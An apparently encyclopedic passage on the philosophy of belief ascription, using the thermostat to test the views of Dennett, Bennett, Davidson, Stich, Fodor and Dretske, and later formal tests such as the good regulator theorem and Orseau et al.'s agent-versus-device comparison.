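But the process never arrives at a single content. The enriched thermostat's state might be about the temperature of the room, the comfort of the people in it, or whatever usually makes strips uncurl and people huddle. Another sensor would rule out some of these and leave others. Dennett accepted this and thought the same was true of people. He used Hilary Putnam's imaginary Twin Earth, which is like Earth except for some difference that nobody there could detect, such as the chemistry of what they call water. If someone secretly swapped you with your double on Twin Earth, you would not notice, just as a simple controller cannot detect whether it is regulating temperature or speed.

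Dennett held that settling what a belief is about requires adding facts about where the believer is. Your belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in your cellar, and the thermostat's state is about the boiler at the other end of its wire. He asked what other boiler anyone would want to say it was about. This works for choosing between boilers, but it doesn't help to choose between the room and the strip, because the thermostat is causally linked to both, and more closely to the strip.

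Whether this matters depends on what one requires of a belief. Searle held that a thirsty person wants water under one aspect and not another, and nothing in the enriched thermostat would settle such a fine distinction. Dennett accepted that there is sometimes no fact about exactly which beliefs a person has, and that two interpretations may be equally good. He cited McCarthy's comparison with cryptograms as a reason to think that such ties hardly ever matter in practice for people, but the table shows that ties are normal for a simple thermostat.

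### No magic moment

Dennett concluded from this series of additions that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat becomes something that really represents the world. The simple thermostat has a minimally demanding representation, fancier thermostats have more demanding ones, household robots would have still more demanding ones, and people are at the end of the series.

The lack of a sharp boundary between thermostats and people doesn't show that thermostats have beliefs. No particular centimetre makes a growing child tall, but a newborn baby is not tall. In the same way, a thermostat could have no beliefs and a person plenty, with many cases in between where the question has no definite answer. Dennett also included the thermostat because the same principles and problems of interpretation come up at both ends of the series. But that doesn't show that both ends have beliefs, just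 as being able to measure a baby with a tape measure doesn't show that the baby is tall.

The argument is still a problem for anyone who believes in a sharp threshold for real belief, though not for someone who thinks the threshold is blurred. Anyone who believes in a sharp threshold has to say whether the eye, the ear or the news about Winnipeg gave the thermostat its first real belief, and any answer will look arbitrary.

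Dennett's remarks also suggest that a gradual series can include large changes in the machinery. He thought that adding ten per cent more inputs to a system tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude, so designs soon become unworkable. He inferred that the brain must have an economical and extendable way of representing things, and human language is the only example we have. He thought the idea that thought has its own language was worth pursuing but far from certain. If it is true, people have an internal language that thermostats lack entirely, even if no single step in the series introduced it. He conceded that we learn very little about how a complex intentional system works inside by understanding a simple one.

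In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) gave another reason for resisting a boundary. He was working with a group at MIT building a humanoid robot called Cog, and he said the group would not be impressed to hear that Cog lacked intrinsic intentionality, unless the lack would make it blunder about or fail to learn what they wanted it to learn. It is reasonable to ask Searle what difference intrinsic intentionality would make to Cog's performance, but one can also ask someone who ascribes beliefs to a thermostat what difference those beliefs make, since the thermostat regulates the temperature equally well whether or not we grant it any.

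### How much prediction is enough?

Dennett's definition of a believer requires behaviour that is "reliably and voluminously" predictable from the intentional stance. When he repeated the claim later in the same paper, just before discussing the thermostat, he wrote only "reliably". Whether the thermostat counts as a believer may depend on which version we use. If reliability were enough, the thermostat would be a better believer than any human, since it never forgets, gets tired or changes its mind.

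"Voluminously" is harder to interpret, because it could refer to the number of predictions or to their variety. With the intentional stance, we can predict each of the thousands of times a thermostat switches in a winter, but we only ever predict that it will switch on or off. Dennett's other examples suggest that he had variety in mind. He imagined the US secretary of state announcing that he was a paid agent of the KGB, and pointed out that we could predict that the president would confer with the cabinet and relieve him of his duties, and that there would be a news conference, then editorials, then letters to the editors. That one announcement supports dozens of different predictions, while the news that a room is cold supports only one about its thermostat.

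If variety is what counts, the simple thermostat is not a believer in the fullest sense, although the intentional stance works on it a little. This view fits Dennett's descriptions of the thermostat. He called it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention for more than a moment, and referred to its "belief-like states" and to "a state we called a belief". The view fits less well with his claim that to really and truly believe something is just to be an intentional system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. The most predictive intentional interpretation of a thermostat in a cold room includes the belief that the room is too cold.

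*Intentional Systems Theory* (Dennett, 2007), a chapter in a handbook published in 2009, still described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. That makes it an intentional system, but leaves open whether the simplest such systems have beliefs or only something like beliefs. Dennett had said in 1971 that the choice of word makes no difference to what anyone predicts, and that seems right, at least for the thermostat.

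## Attempts to say what a thermostat lacks (1970s–1990s)

Dennett thought that nobody could pick out the step at which a gradually improved thermostat acquires its first real belief. Jonathan Bennett, Donald Davidson, Stephen Stich, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske still thought that an ordinary thermostat lacks something definite, and they proposed conditions for belief that anyone can compare with the device. These conditions concern how a system behaves, how its states connect with one another and with the world, or how it came to work as it does. Searle had not offered conditions that could be used this way, because most of the features on his list belong only to some beliefs, and his later appeal to consciousness gives no test for a machine.

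### One mechanism or many

Bennett agreed with Dennett on most things and thought there was something to learn from taking the intentional stance towards a thermostat. For him, the core of belief and desire is that a system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. A thermostat fits at least the outline of this, since it does something that warms the room. Bennett denied that even the outline fits a vending machine described by the philosopher Ned Block. In its first state, the machine sells a Coke for a dime. If someone puts in a nickel instead, it moves to a second state, in which it sells a Coke for one more nickel. Block called the second state a low-level analogue of wanting a nickel. Bennett objected that nothing the machine does gets a nickel into it.

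Bennett denied that thermostats have beliefs because they fail a requirement he called the unity condition in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. The condition grew out of an argument in his 1976 book *Linguistic Behaviour*. Suppose we can explain a class of a system's inputs and outputs by saying that, each time, the system did what it thought was the way to get some goal G. Under the unity condition, the system's beliefs and desires are genuine only if no single mechanistic generalisation also covers that class.

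Bennett imagined a thermostat set to 68 °F. On the goal-based account, it does what it can to keep the room close to 68. On the mechanistic account, its switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 and opens whenever it rises to 70. The mechanistic account covers every case without mentioning a goal or a belief, so the thermostat fails the condition.

An animal that hunts rabbits passes Bennett's test. It finds them by sight, smell or sound, and catches them by running, digging, swimming or keeping still. The hunts share no single kind of stimulus or movement. They are alike only in that the animal had evidence that something it could do would get it food, and did it. A physiologist could explain each hunt more deeply, but the explanation in terms of beliefs, unlike hers, groups the hunts together and separates them from the times when the animal ran for some other reason. It also supports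 a prediction that Bennett thought we could not otherwise make: "It will go after that rabbit somehow".

Many simple animals are more like the thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett described a creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus and one movement cover the whole pattern, so there is nothing for beliefs to unify. The condition comes in degrees, because explaining a system's behavior may take two mechanisms or thousands. Bennett was content to call some intermediate cases "so-so", but the thermostat falls short of even those.

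Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could stop counting as having beliefs when somebody discovered how it worked. Bennett replied that what matters is whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. Dennett's definition needed a criterion like this, which doesn't depend on what the observer knows. An engineer and a child know different things about the same thermostat, but one switching rule covers its behaviour regardless of who observes it. Nozick's Martians could predict people without mentioning beliefs, but they would still find no single stimulus or movement common to everyone who orders shares.

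The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, on this view, a creature with only one way of catching flies would have no beliefs about catching them. Bennett answered that few people feel strongly that a creature is thinking if one kind of stimulus always sets off one kind of movement, and that if many different clues lead to that movement, the creature meets the condition after all. The reply is fair for a creature that does nothing else. But people also have habits that fit a simple rule, such as reaching for the switch whenever a room is dark, and surely they believe that the switch works the light. Bennett could say that the rest of their behaviour is varied enough to justify ascribing beliefs to them, including this one. But then the condition would apply to whole systems, and we couldn't use it to identify which bits of behaviour involve a belief.

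Bennett's step from "unnecessary" to "false" is harder to accept. Two accounts that cover the same cases can both be true, just as it is true that the heating keeps the room near 68 °F even though the switching rule explains how. Bennett relied on the premise that ascriptions of belief are nothing if they don't explain, and that something explains only if it would have allowed a prediction. But the belief account of a thermostat does allow predictions, the same ones that the switching rule gives us. So the unity condition is a good reason to think that we don't need to ascribe beliefs to thermostats, but a weaker reason to think that they have none.

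A more elaborate controller could meet the condition to some extent if it detected cold with a metal strip, an infrared camera and a microphone that picks up complaints, and warmed the room by lighting the furnace, closing the blinds or shutting a window. Bennett would also want to know why all these mechanisms are in one device. He imagined a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. All the cities happen to have a ward system of government, but this is a coincidence, so nobody could use it to predict which city Joe will hate next. An animal's many ways of getting food are not a coincidence if evolution kept them because they get food, or if the animal can learn what works. Bennett allowed that a designer could also explain why the mechanisms are together, so the wall thermostat fails because it is too simple, not because it is an artefact.

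### One belief or many

McCarthy wanted to ascribe mental qualities to machines one at a time. Davidson and Stich thought this could not work for beliefs, because what a belief is about depends on the system's other beliefs. This view, called holism about content, implies that a state is the belief that *p* only if the system also has many other beliefs that bear on *p* in the right way.

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson discussed a dog that barks up an oak tree after a cat has run off. We might say the dog believes that the cat went up that tree. Davidson thought we would have no reason to call this a belief about a tree unless the dog also had many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, that they need soil and water, or that they have leaves or needles. He didn't think there was a fixed list of these beliefs.

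Stich's best-known example, from a 1983 book, is an old woman he called Mrs. T. In her youth she knew all about President McKinley's assassination. Late in life she lost her memory, but when someone asked what had happened to McKinley, she still answered that he had been assassinated. She could not say what an assassination was, or whether McKinley was dead. Most people hesitate to say that she believed McKinley was assassinated, even though she produced the right sentence.

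Dennett's approach also requires many beliefs. Stich (2011) explained in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, that anyone who treats an object as an intentional system must attribute to it a substantial range of beliefs and desires, namely those that would be rational given its nature and history. The range for a thermostat is small. McCarthy gave it three beliefs, and Dennett, for the sake of argument, gave it about half a dozen. A person who thinks a room is too cold will usually also think that rooms contain air, that open windows let heat out and that a jumper helps.

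Holism may deny the thermostat every belief, or only the beliefs that we can put into our words. Stich argued in 1979 that we describe an animal's belief with a sentence of our own, which fits only if the animal's other beliefs are enough like ours. A dog has many states that combine with its desires and perceptions much as our beliefs do, so it may believe something about the bone in the garden that no English sentence captures. McCarthy could say the same of his thermostat, since he had already written that the structure of "The room is too cold" belongs to our language.

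The comparison with the dog fails, though, because a very patient observer could learn how the dog's states relate to one another and invent new words for them. A thermostat's contact has only two positions, each of which excludes the other, and the observer would have nothing more to learn about how they relate. If a state gets its content from its relations to other beliefs, the contact's state has no content at all, rather than content we can't express. But someone who thinks a causal link to the world can give a state content without other beliefs could still allow the thermostat one very thin belief.

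Davidson also argued that nobody can have a belief without grasping that beliefs can be true or false. If he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none, he is surprised, and surprise involves realising that his belief was false. If someone removes a lamp that was heating a thermostat, the strip cools and the contact closes, but no part of the device registers that its earlier state was wrong. Davidson's requirement excludes thermostats, but he thought that only creatures with language meet it, so on his view dogs and babies have no beliefs either. Many people will find that consequence unacceptable. A dog that digs in the wrong place and then tries somewhere else seems to correct a mistake without thinking about its own thoughts.

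Without this extra argument, holism has a different problem. It is hard to say how many other beliefs a believer needs, and which ones. If they all matter, two people who disagree about whether trees feel pain can't both believe that the cat is up a tree, and nobody can change their mind about one thing without changing all their beliefs. Stich answered that content is a matter of similarity, so two people share a belief when their beliefs are similar enough for the purpose at hand. This explains how people who disagree can share beliefs, but it makes ascribing a belief depend on how similar the believer is to whoever is describing it. Searle had complained that ascriptions to thermostats depend on the observer, and on Stich's account ascriptions to people do too.

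### Properties that no law covers

Fodor couldn't appeal to holism, because he thought that a person could have the concept of a cow without having any other concept, such as milk or animal. He also thought that minds work by processing internal representations. Critics asked why, if people have such representations, paramecia (single-celled pond organisms) and paper clips don't have them too. He answered in his 1986 paper "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations".

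Fodor held that only creatures that respond selectively to nonnomic properties have mental representations. Nonnomic properties are those that, unlike nomic ones, don't figure in laws of nature. *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (1989) gives the example of being a crumpled shirt. Physicists have laws about the wavelength and intensity of light, but none about crumpled shirts. A person can still pick out the crumpled shirts in a pile of laundry, whatever their colour and in almost any light.

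A sensor works because some law connects the property it detects to a change in the sensor. No law connects crumpled shirts as such to changes in the eye, so a person has to work out from colours and edges that there is a crumpled shirt on the chair. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981) had defended a similar view of perception against the psychologist James Gibson, who held that perceivers pick up certain properties of their surroundings directly. They argued that perceiving involves inference, and that inferring consists in transforming mental representations. A creature that responds only to what its sensors detect has nothing to infer and so doesn't need representations.

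Temperature is a clear case of a nomic property, one that figures in laws of nature. The laws of thermal expansion connect the temperature of the brass and steel to the curl of the strip, so on Fodor's condition the thermostat represents nothing. The thermostat responds to a temperature chosen to suit the householder, not, as someone might object, to the room's being *too cold*, which no law of nature covers. A room that is too cold for a man in a T-shirt may be fine once he puts on a coat, but putting on the coat doesn't move the thermostat's contact.

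It is less clear whether other machines meet Fodor's condition. A supermarket scanner responds to the prices of goods, and prices are not part of any law of nature. Fodor could reply that the scanner responds only to dark and light stripes, which affect its photocell according to the laws of optics, and that the shop has matched the stripes to the prices. But an eye also responds only to light, and someone could try to redescribe a person's response to shirts as a response to patterns of light. If the redescription succeeds, the person does no better on Fodor's test than the scanner. If Fodor says that the person is *really* responding to shirts because she represents them as shirts, he needs to know who has representations before applying his test.

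He could avoid the circle by pointing out that every packet of the same tea has the same stripes, whereas crumpled shirts don't share a pattern of light. That difference is real but very close to Bennett's. In both cases we need a description such as "shirt" or "chance of food" because the stimuli have no simple physical property in common. The 1989 paper concluded that counterexamples leave Fodor's arguments inconclusive. A creature might also detect only warmth and light but remember where the warm places are and find new routes to them. Fodor's condition seems to deny it representations because of what it detects, but what it does with the information looks more important.

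### Why the strip controls the furnace

Dretske began with information, which he took to exist whether or not anyone interprets it. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, defined it in terms of probability. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if

P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1

where *k* is what the receiver already knows about the source. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left only if its reading makes this certain. A thermometer in one house carries no information about the house next door, even if both are at 72 °F, because its reading doesn't depend on the temperature there.

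On this account, if nothing but the air heats the strip in a thermostat that switches the furnace on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, the strip's curvature carries the information that the room is at, say, 19.6 °C. A closed contact carries less information. It guarantees that the room is below 21 °C, but not that the room is below the set point of 20 °C, because the contact stays closed while the room warms from 20 to 21 °C. So strictly speaking, a closed contact doesn't carry the information that the room is colder than the householder wants.

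Dretske insisted on a probability of 1 partly because information has to survive being passed on. Suppose the position of the contact made it 91 per cent likely that the strip was cool, and a cool strip made it 91 per cent likely that the room was cold. The contact might then make a cold room only about 83 per cent likely. If the standard were 90 per cent, each link would meet it, but information could still be lost along the chain. Hardly anything is certain if we count every possibility, since a spring might snap. Dretske answered that talk of information takes some conditions as fixed, such as the spring's working normally, and he admitted that what we may take as fixed is partly a practical matter.

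Dretske accepted that thermometers and voltmeters have a trace of intentionality, because they can carry the information that something is F without carrying the information that it is G, even if every F happens to be G. But a belief needs more. Beliefs are often false, but no signal can carry false information, since the probability of something false is never 1. Dretske also thought that nothing like belief occurs until a system throws information away. Someone who glances around a room with 28 people in it takes in all 28 but doesn't come to believe that there are 28, because she hasn't counted. Recognising something involves picking out one piece of information and dropping the rest. The thermostat does a little of this, since the contact ignores the difference between 12 °C and 15 °C.

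In Dretske's view, the thermostat lacks the right history. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he distinguished triggering causes, which set a process off, from structuring causes, which explain why the trigger has that effect. He later illustrated this with a computer in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, but the hardware and the program are the structuring causes. When a thermostat lights the furnace, the trigger is a drop in temperature, and the structuring cause is whatever led somebody to connect its bimetallic strip to the furnace.

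Dretske wrote that the thermostat's metal strip gets the job of switching the furnace on because of what it indicates about the room's temperature. But this fact has an effect only through the manufacturers, who know that the strip indicates temperature and want something that does. If they had believed this about a useless piece of metal, they would have connected that to the furnace instead. So the manufacturers' beliefs and desires explain the connection. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* points out that the thermostat still served Dretske as a model of how belief and desire combine, because the strip's reading turns the furnace on only when it is below the temperature on the dial.

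In an animal that learns, the information an internal state carries can help determine what that state causes, without a designer. Suppose a rat is in a box where pressing a bar brings food, but only while a tone is sounding. The tone produces a brain state, C. At first the rat presses the bar at random. The presses that bring food strengthen the connection between C and pressing, because C occurs when the tone does. Eventually C makes the rat press the bar. What C indicated is now part of the reason it controls the rat's movements, so its meaning is a structuring cause of the rat's behavior. C has also acquired the function of indicating the tone, which it can fail to perform. If a squeaking hinge triggers C, the rat has something like a false belief.

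*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports that many critics thought Dretske had explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but they had wanted to know how meaning makes a difference on each occasion. When the rat presses the bar on a particular afternoon, nerve cells move its paw, and they would move it in the same way whatever C had indicated in the past. Dretske could reply that when we ask why the rat pressed the bar, we usually want to know why it responded to the tone by doing that rather than scratching its ear, and its history does explain that. The 2003 paper tried to extend Dretske's account of behaviour to mental states themselves, so that they could be triggering causes too.

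### A thermostat that adjusts itself

If the thermostat lacks the ability to learn, we should be able to build one that has it. Some easy ways of doing so would not count. A thermostat might measure how long the room takes to warm up and start the furnace earlier on cold mornings. It would then be changing its timing based on results, and Perry might have been more willing to apply terms like "good" and "bad" to it, since he had reserved them for adjustments that can themselves be modified. But a manufacturer would still have connected the strip to the furnace, so Dretske could give the same verdict as before.

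A different controller is a harder case for him. Suppose it has sensors for temperature, light, sound and humidity, but at first it turns the furnace on and off at random. The householder presses a button whenever she likes what it has just done. Each press strengthens the connections between the readings at that moment and the action the controller took. By the end of the winter, a low temperature reading starts the furnace, and the other sensors have no effect. Nobody chose the temperature sensor for this job. It gained control because low readings occurred in cold rooms, and the householder pressed the button when the furnace heated a cold room.

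This case closely resembles the rat's. The builder decided what would count as a reward for the controller, but an experimenter also made the rat's food depend on pressing the bar. Dretske's defenders might say that the rat needs the food, whereas nothing goes well or badly for the controller. That may be right, but then the controller lacks a desire, and its lack of a belief would have to follow from that. If it doesn't follow, Dretske's account seems to give the controller a belief about temperature, or at least something close to one.

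The trained controller fails the other conditions, however. One reading still leads to one action, so Bennett's unity condition excludes it just as it excludes an untrained one. It still has no network of beliefs, and it still responds only to temperature, which is no reason to ascribe representations under Fodor's condition. Bennett did think that learning matters, but as one of two ways, along with evolution, that a complicated pattern of behaviour could be more than a coincidence.

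Suppose a factory copies the trained connections into a thousand new controllers. On Dretske's account, the original's state controls the furnace because of what it indicated, while each copy's state controls it because a manufacturer wanted that. So the original has the belief and the copies lack it, although no test of their behaviour or wiring could tell them apart. Dretske could compare them to a banknote and a perfect forgery, which also differ only in their history. But people care whether a banknote is genuine because the law treats forgeries differently, and it is hard to see why anyone trying to understand the controllers would care which was the original.

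### The candle under the strip

Each condition also implies whether the thermostat is mistaken when the child in McCarthy's example holds a candle under it. Suppose the room is at 15 °C, but the flame has heated the strip to 25 °C and the contact has opened. The contact's state is mistaken if it is about the room, but correct if it is about the strip.

Bennett's switching rule mentions the temperature of the thermostat itself, so it covers the candle case without an exception and without attributing a mistake to the thermostat. He had considered a similar question about an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes gets windblown bark instead. It may think each time that it is getting a fly, and be wrong about the bark, or it may think only that it is getting something small and dark, and never be wrong. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett suggested looking at the rest of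 what the animal does. If it catches flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that it is after flies. A thermostat does nothing else with rooms or strips that could settle the matter. This didn't worry Bennett, because we can say that a very simple machine makes no errors without having to say the same of animals.

Holists would say the thermostat is neither mistaken nor correct, because it has no other beliefs that connect the contact's state with the room. Dennett's enriched thermostat, which can also see people shivering, does better here because its other states can conflict with the strip's. On Fodor's condition the thermostat makes no mistake either. The strip's own temperature determines its curl with or without a candle nearby, while the room's temperature does so only when nothing else is heating the strip. The law therefore relates the strip's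 shape to its own temperature, and heating the strip with a candle doesn't violate it.

On Dretske's account, a thermostat can be wrong. Suppose the strip is warmer than 19 °C but the room is not. The open contact carries the information that the strip is above 19 °C, but it can't carry the information that the room is, because that is false. If the strip's function is to indicate the room's temperature, however, it misrepresents the room as warm. In a shop-bought thermostat, the manufacturer gave the strip that function, so the reading is a mistake by the manufacturer's standard.

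The training doesn't settle whether a low reading is about the room or the temperature sensor, even though it might seem to give the controller a standard of its own. The householder pressed the button when a cold room got warmer, and she didn't care about the sensor. But in an ordinary winter the room and the sensor are cold at the same times, so a reading that indicated only a cold sensor would have earned the same presses. Sometimes lighting a candle under the temperature sensor during training would have helped. Heating the room would then have earned presses even when the reading was high, as long as the light sensor picked up a flame, and the controller could have learned to check one sensor against the other.

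Tyler Burge and Kim Sterelny later proposed conditions that require something of this type. Burge's is perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a feature of the world as the same while its effects on the senses vary. Sterelny's is robust tracking, which means following a feature by more than one cue. A controller that had learned to allow for candles would go some way towards meeting both conditions. A ceramic heater that gives off no light could still cause it to keep the furnace off in a cold room. But there would now be some reason to call this a mistake about the room, because the controller had learned to keep the furnace on when a flame heated the sensor and the room was cold.

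## Mathematical tests for reading beliefs and goals into a controller (1970–2026)

Bennett, Fodor and Dretske stated their conditions in words, so readers can disagree about how many mechanisms, or what kind of training, a believer needs. Researchers in cybernetics and computer science have tried to replace these judgements with calculations. Their theorems mostly concern models and goals rather than belief. But a model represents how things are, and can do so wrongly, so a controller with a model of its room would have something close to beliefs about the room.

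### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby wanted to prove that anyone who builds a good regulator has to build a model, whether they mean to or not. They thought the proof would also apply to the brain, which regulates its owner's survival.

Their set-up has three parts. S is the set of events in the system, such as the positions of aircraft around an airport. R is the set of events in the regulator, such as the control tower. Together these determine an outcome in a set Z. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes,

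H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more scattered. The best regulator makes it as small as possible.

The proof starts from the assumption that the best regulator sometimes responds to the same system state with different acts that have different outcomes. It could then make the outcomes less scattered by choosing the act with the more common outcome more often, so it was not the best regulator. In each state, therefore, all the acts the best regulator might choose must have the same outcome, and a designer can drop all but one of them without loss. This leaves a function h: S → R that assigns one act to each state. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping *h*". They conceded that other regulators could do equally well without being models, but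 said these would be unnecessarily complex.

A thermostat has roughly this form. The position of its contact depends partly on past temperatures, but the definitions allow for that. However, very little follows from having a function h that assigns acts to states. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that h could assign the same act to every state. If a room stayed steadiest with the furnace always on, a thermostat with its contact welded shut would count as a model of the room. The entropy measure rewards only steadiness, so a furnace that held the house at exactly 35 °C would score perfectly.

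"Model" in this sense is too weak to mean belief, because a belief can be false. The function h pairs each state with an act, and nothing in it could count as the regulator mistaking one state for another. People still cite the theorem to support claims about machine minds. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) replies that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature in the relevant sense, yet nobody concludes from this that it is conscious.

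Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains that in a linear system, a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. A wall thermostat that lets the room swing between 19 and 21 °C does not cancel disturbances perfectly, so the principle does not require it to contain such a copy.

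Ruffini's own version counts bits. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and a regulator R contains a model of a world W if the two share information:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R) > 0

Let Δ be the number of bits by which regulation shortens the shortest description of the record. Ruffini proved that the probability of a particular world and regulator, given the record, is at most C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ), where C is a constant and M(W:R) is the number of bits of information the two share. So the more a regulator simplifies the record, the more information one should expect it to share with its world. But suppose a winter's temperatures take 5,000 bits to describe without heating and 1,000 with it. A thermostat whose rule takes 50 bits can't share much more than 50 bits with its world, so the bound makes this pairing extremely improbable, even though millions of houses have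 such thermostats. The bound applies to the expectations of an observer who assumes short programs are more likely and hasn't looked inside the thermostat. Good regulation may give that observer a reason to expect a rich model, but it doesn't show that a given thermostat has one.

### Beliefs that fit a good regulator

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) kept the idea behind the 1970 theorem but redefined "model". They asked when an observer can consistently ascribe beliefs to a regulator.

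In one framework, a controller in internal state x takes the action r(x). The environment then changes and returns a sensor value s, and the controller moves to a new state u(x,s). An observer chooses a good set G, the combinations of controller and environment states that count as success. The controller is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that is closed, meaning that every combination in R leads to a combination in R. A controller and environment that start in R therefore never leave G.

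The observer can now read beliefs off R. When the controller is in state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

ψ(x) = {y : (x,y) ∈ R}

These beliefs must change as a careful reasoner's would. Someone who knows that the environment is in a set of states B, takes an action a and receives the value s can work out which states the environment may now be in. Call that set update(B,a,s). Virgo and colleagues allow the reasoner to forget some of this information, but not to rule out a state that is still possible:

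update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x,s))

They proved that the beliefs meet this condition exactly when R is closed. So a controller is a good regulator if and only if an observer can ascribe to it beliefs that update consistently and imply that its goal is being met.

Suppose that the room warms by one degree per step when the furnace is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat's contact closes at 19 °C and opens at 21 °C. In the normal cycle, the room is at 19 or 20 °C when the contact is closed and at 20 or 21 °C when it is open. These four combinations of contact and temperature form R. When the contact is closed, the thermostat therefore believes that the room is at 19 or 20 °C. If its sensor then reads 20 °C, a careful reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 20 °C, but the contact stays closed, so the ascribed belief does not change.

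McCarthy's method and the theorem ascribe conflicting beliefs to a thermostat calling for heat at 19 °C. McCarthy would have said that it believes the room is too cold. Under the theorem, it must believe that the room is fine, since 19 and 20 °C are both in the good set. A regulator that believed it was already outside the good set would have failed by its own standard.

The theorem assumes discrete time and a deterministic system, but not linearity or a controller that can observe its whole environment. It needs few other assumptions because the observer decides where the controller ends, what counts as good and which closed set to use. Virgo and colleagues accept that another observer may ascribe different beliefs to the same system. The observer also chooses the environment, because the theorem covers any environment that the controller could regulate. If the same contact could control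 the water in a tank, as in Dennett's example, then it has beliefs about water in the same sense.

If the room is chosen as the environment, the candle under the strip gives the thermostat a false belief that the room is at 20 or 21 °C, but if the strip is chosen, the thermostat has no belief about the room.

Even a doorstop passes the test. It has only one state, so the belief ascribed to it never changes, however complicated the environment. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. A thermostat has two states, which makes its interpretation slightly less trivial, but Virgo and colleagues do not measure the difference.

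### Which description is shorter?

Even if beliefs and goals are easy to ascribe, we can ask when they are worth ascribing. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A "device" description treats the system's outputs as direct responses to its inputs, while an "agent" description specifies a goal and assumes that the system chooses its outputs to achieve it. Dennett's "Real Patterns" had compared descriptions only with a bit map, whereas this method compares the agent description with the device description.

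Suppose the system has received inputs x and produced outputs y. Each device description gives those outputs some probability, and M_d(y|x) is the weighted average over all of them. M_g(y|x) is the corresponding average over goals. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x,y) = M_g(y|x) / (M_d(y|x) + M_g(y|x))

In the most general version, a description ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight.

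Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle could respond only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Described as an agent, it could have the goal of reaching any one of the balloons, with some allowance for wrong moves. Each description's score in the table is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the triangle's moves, so lower is better.

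| What the triangle did | Cost as device | Cost as agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned when it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changed balloons on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
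| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

On the straight run to the magenta balloon, the moves were more than 900 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only if the method allows rare changes of goal. Without that allowance, the agent description's score rises to 92.14, which is worse than the device description's score (lower is better).

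The results depend on which descriptions the test includes. The test gave the random walk a 0.92 probability of being a device, although neither description explains it well. Orseau and colleagues admit that the triangle that turned at walls might seem to want to avoid them, but avoiding walls was not among the four goals in the test, so the agent description was unlikely to receive a high probability.

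They discussed a thermostat informally, without running the method on one, and placed it "on the knife edge". One can describe it by the rule that it starts heating when the temperature is below the setting, or by the goal of keeping the temperature close to the setting. The two descriptions are about equally simple.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the tie. Suppose the possible temperatures are divided into 100 bands. An arbitrary rule that assigns "on" or "off" to each band takes 100 bits to specify. A threshold rule, which assigns "on" only below a certain band, takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, because only that band has to be specified. Specifying a target band as the goal also takes about 6.6 bits, so if both descriptions fit the record perfectly, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is one half. The tie remains when the dead band is added. There are 4,950 ways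 to choose two different bands, so the rule and the goal of staying within that range with as few switches as possible each take about 12.3 bits.

But the count leaves out part of the goal-based description. To get from a target of 20 °C to what the contact does, one must also know that the furnace warms the room and work out the best action. Orseau and colleagues don't count this planning when they weigh agents. They noticed that this could make everything look like an agent if devices were penalised for computing time, and to compensate they suggested reducing a goal's weight from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. Applied to the simple count, that change gives the target a weight of 1/10,000, against 1/100 for the threshold. The probability that the same thermostat is an agent then falls from one half to about one per cent.

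Orseau and colleagues' third informal example was the policy network in AlphaGo, a program for playing the board game go. The network takes in a board position and outputs a move, and it plays at a high level even without the program's search through future moves. It is entirely reactive, like the simplest thermostat, but describing it mechanically would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. On this test, the network differs from the thermostat in the length of its mechanical description, not in memory or foresight.

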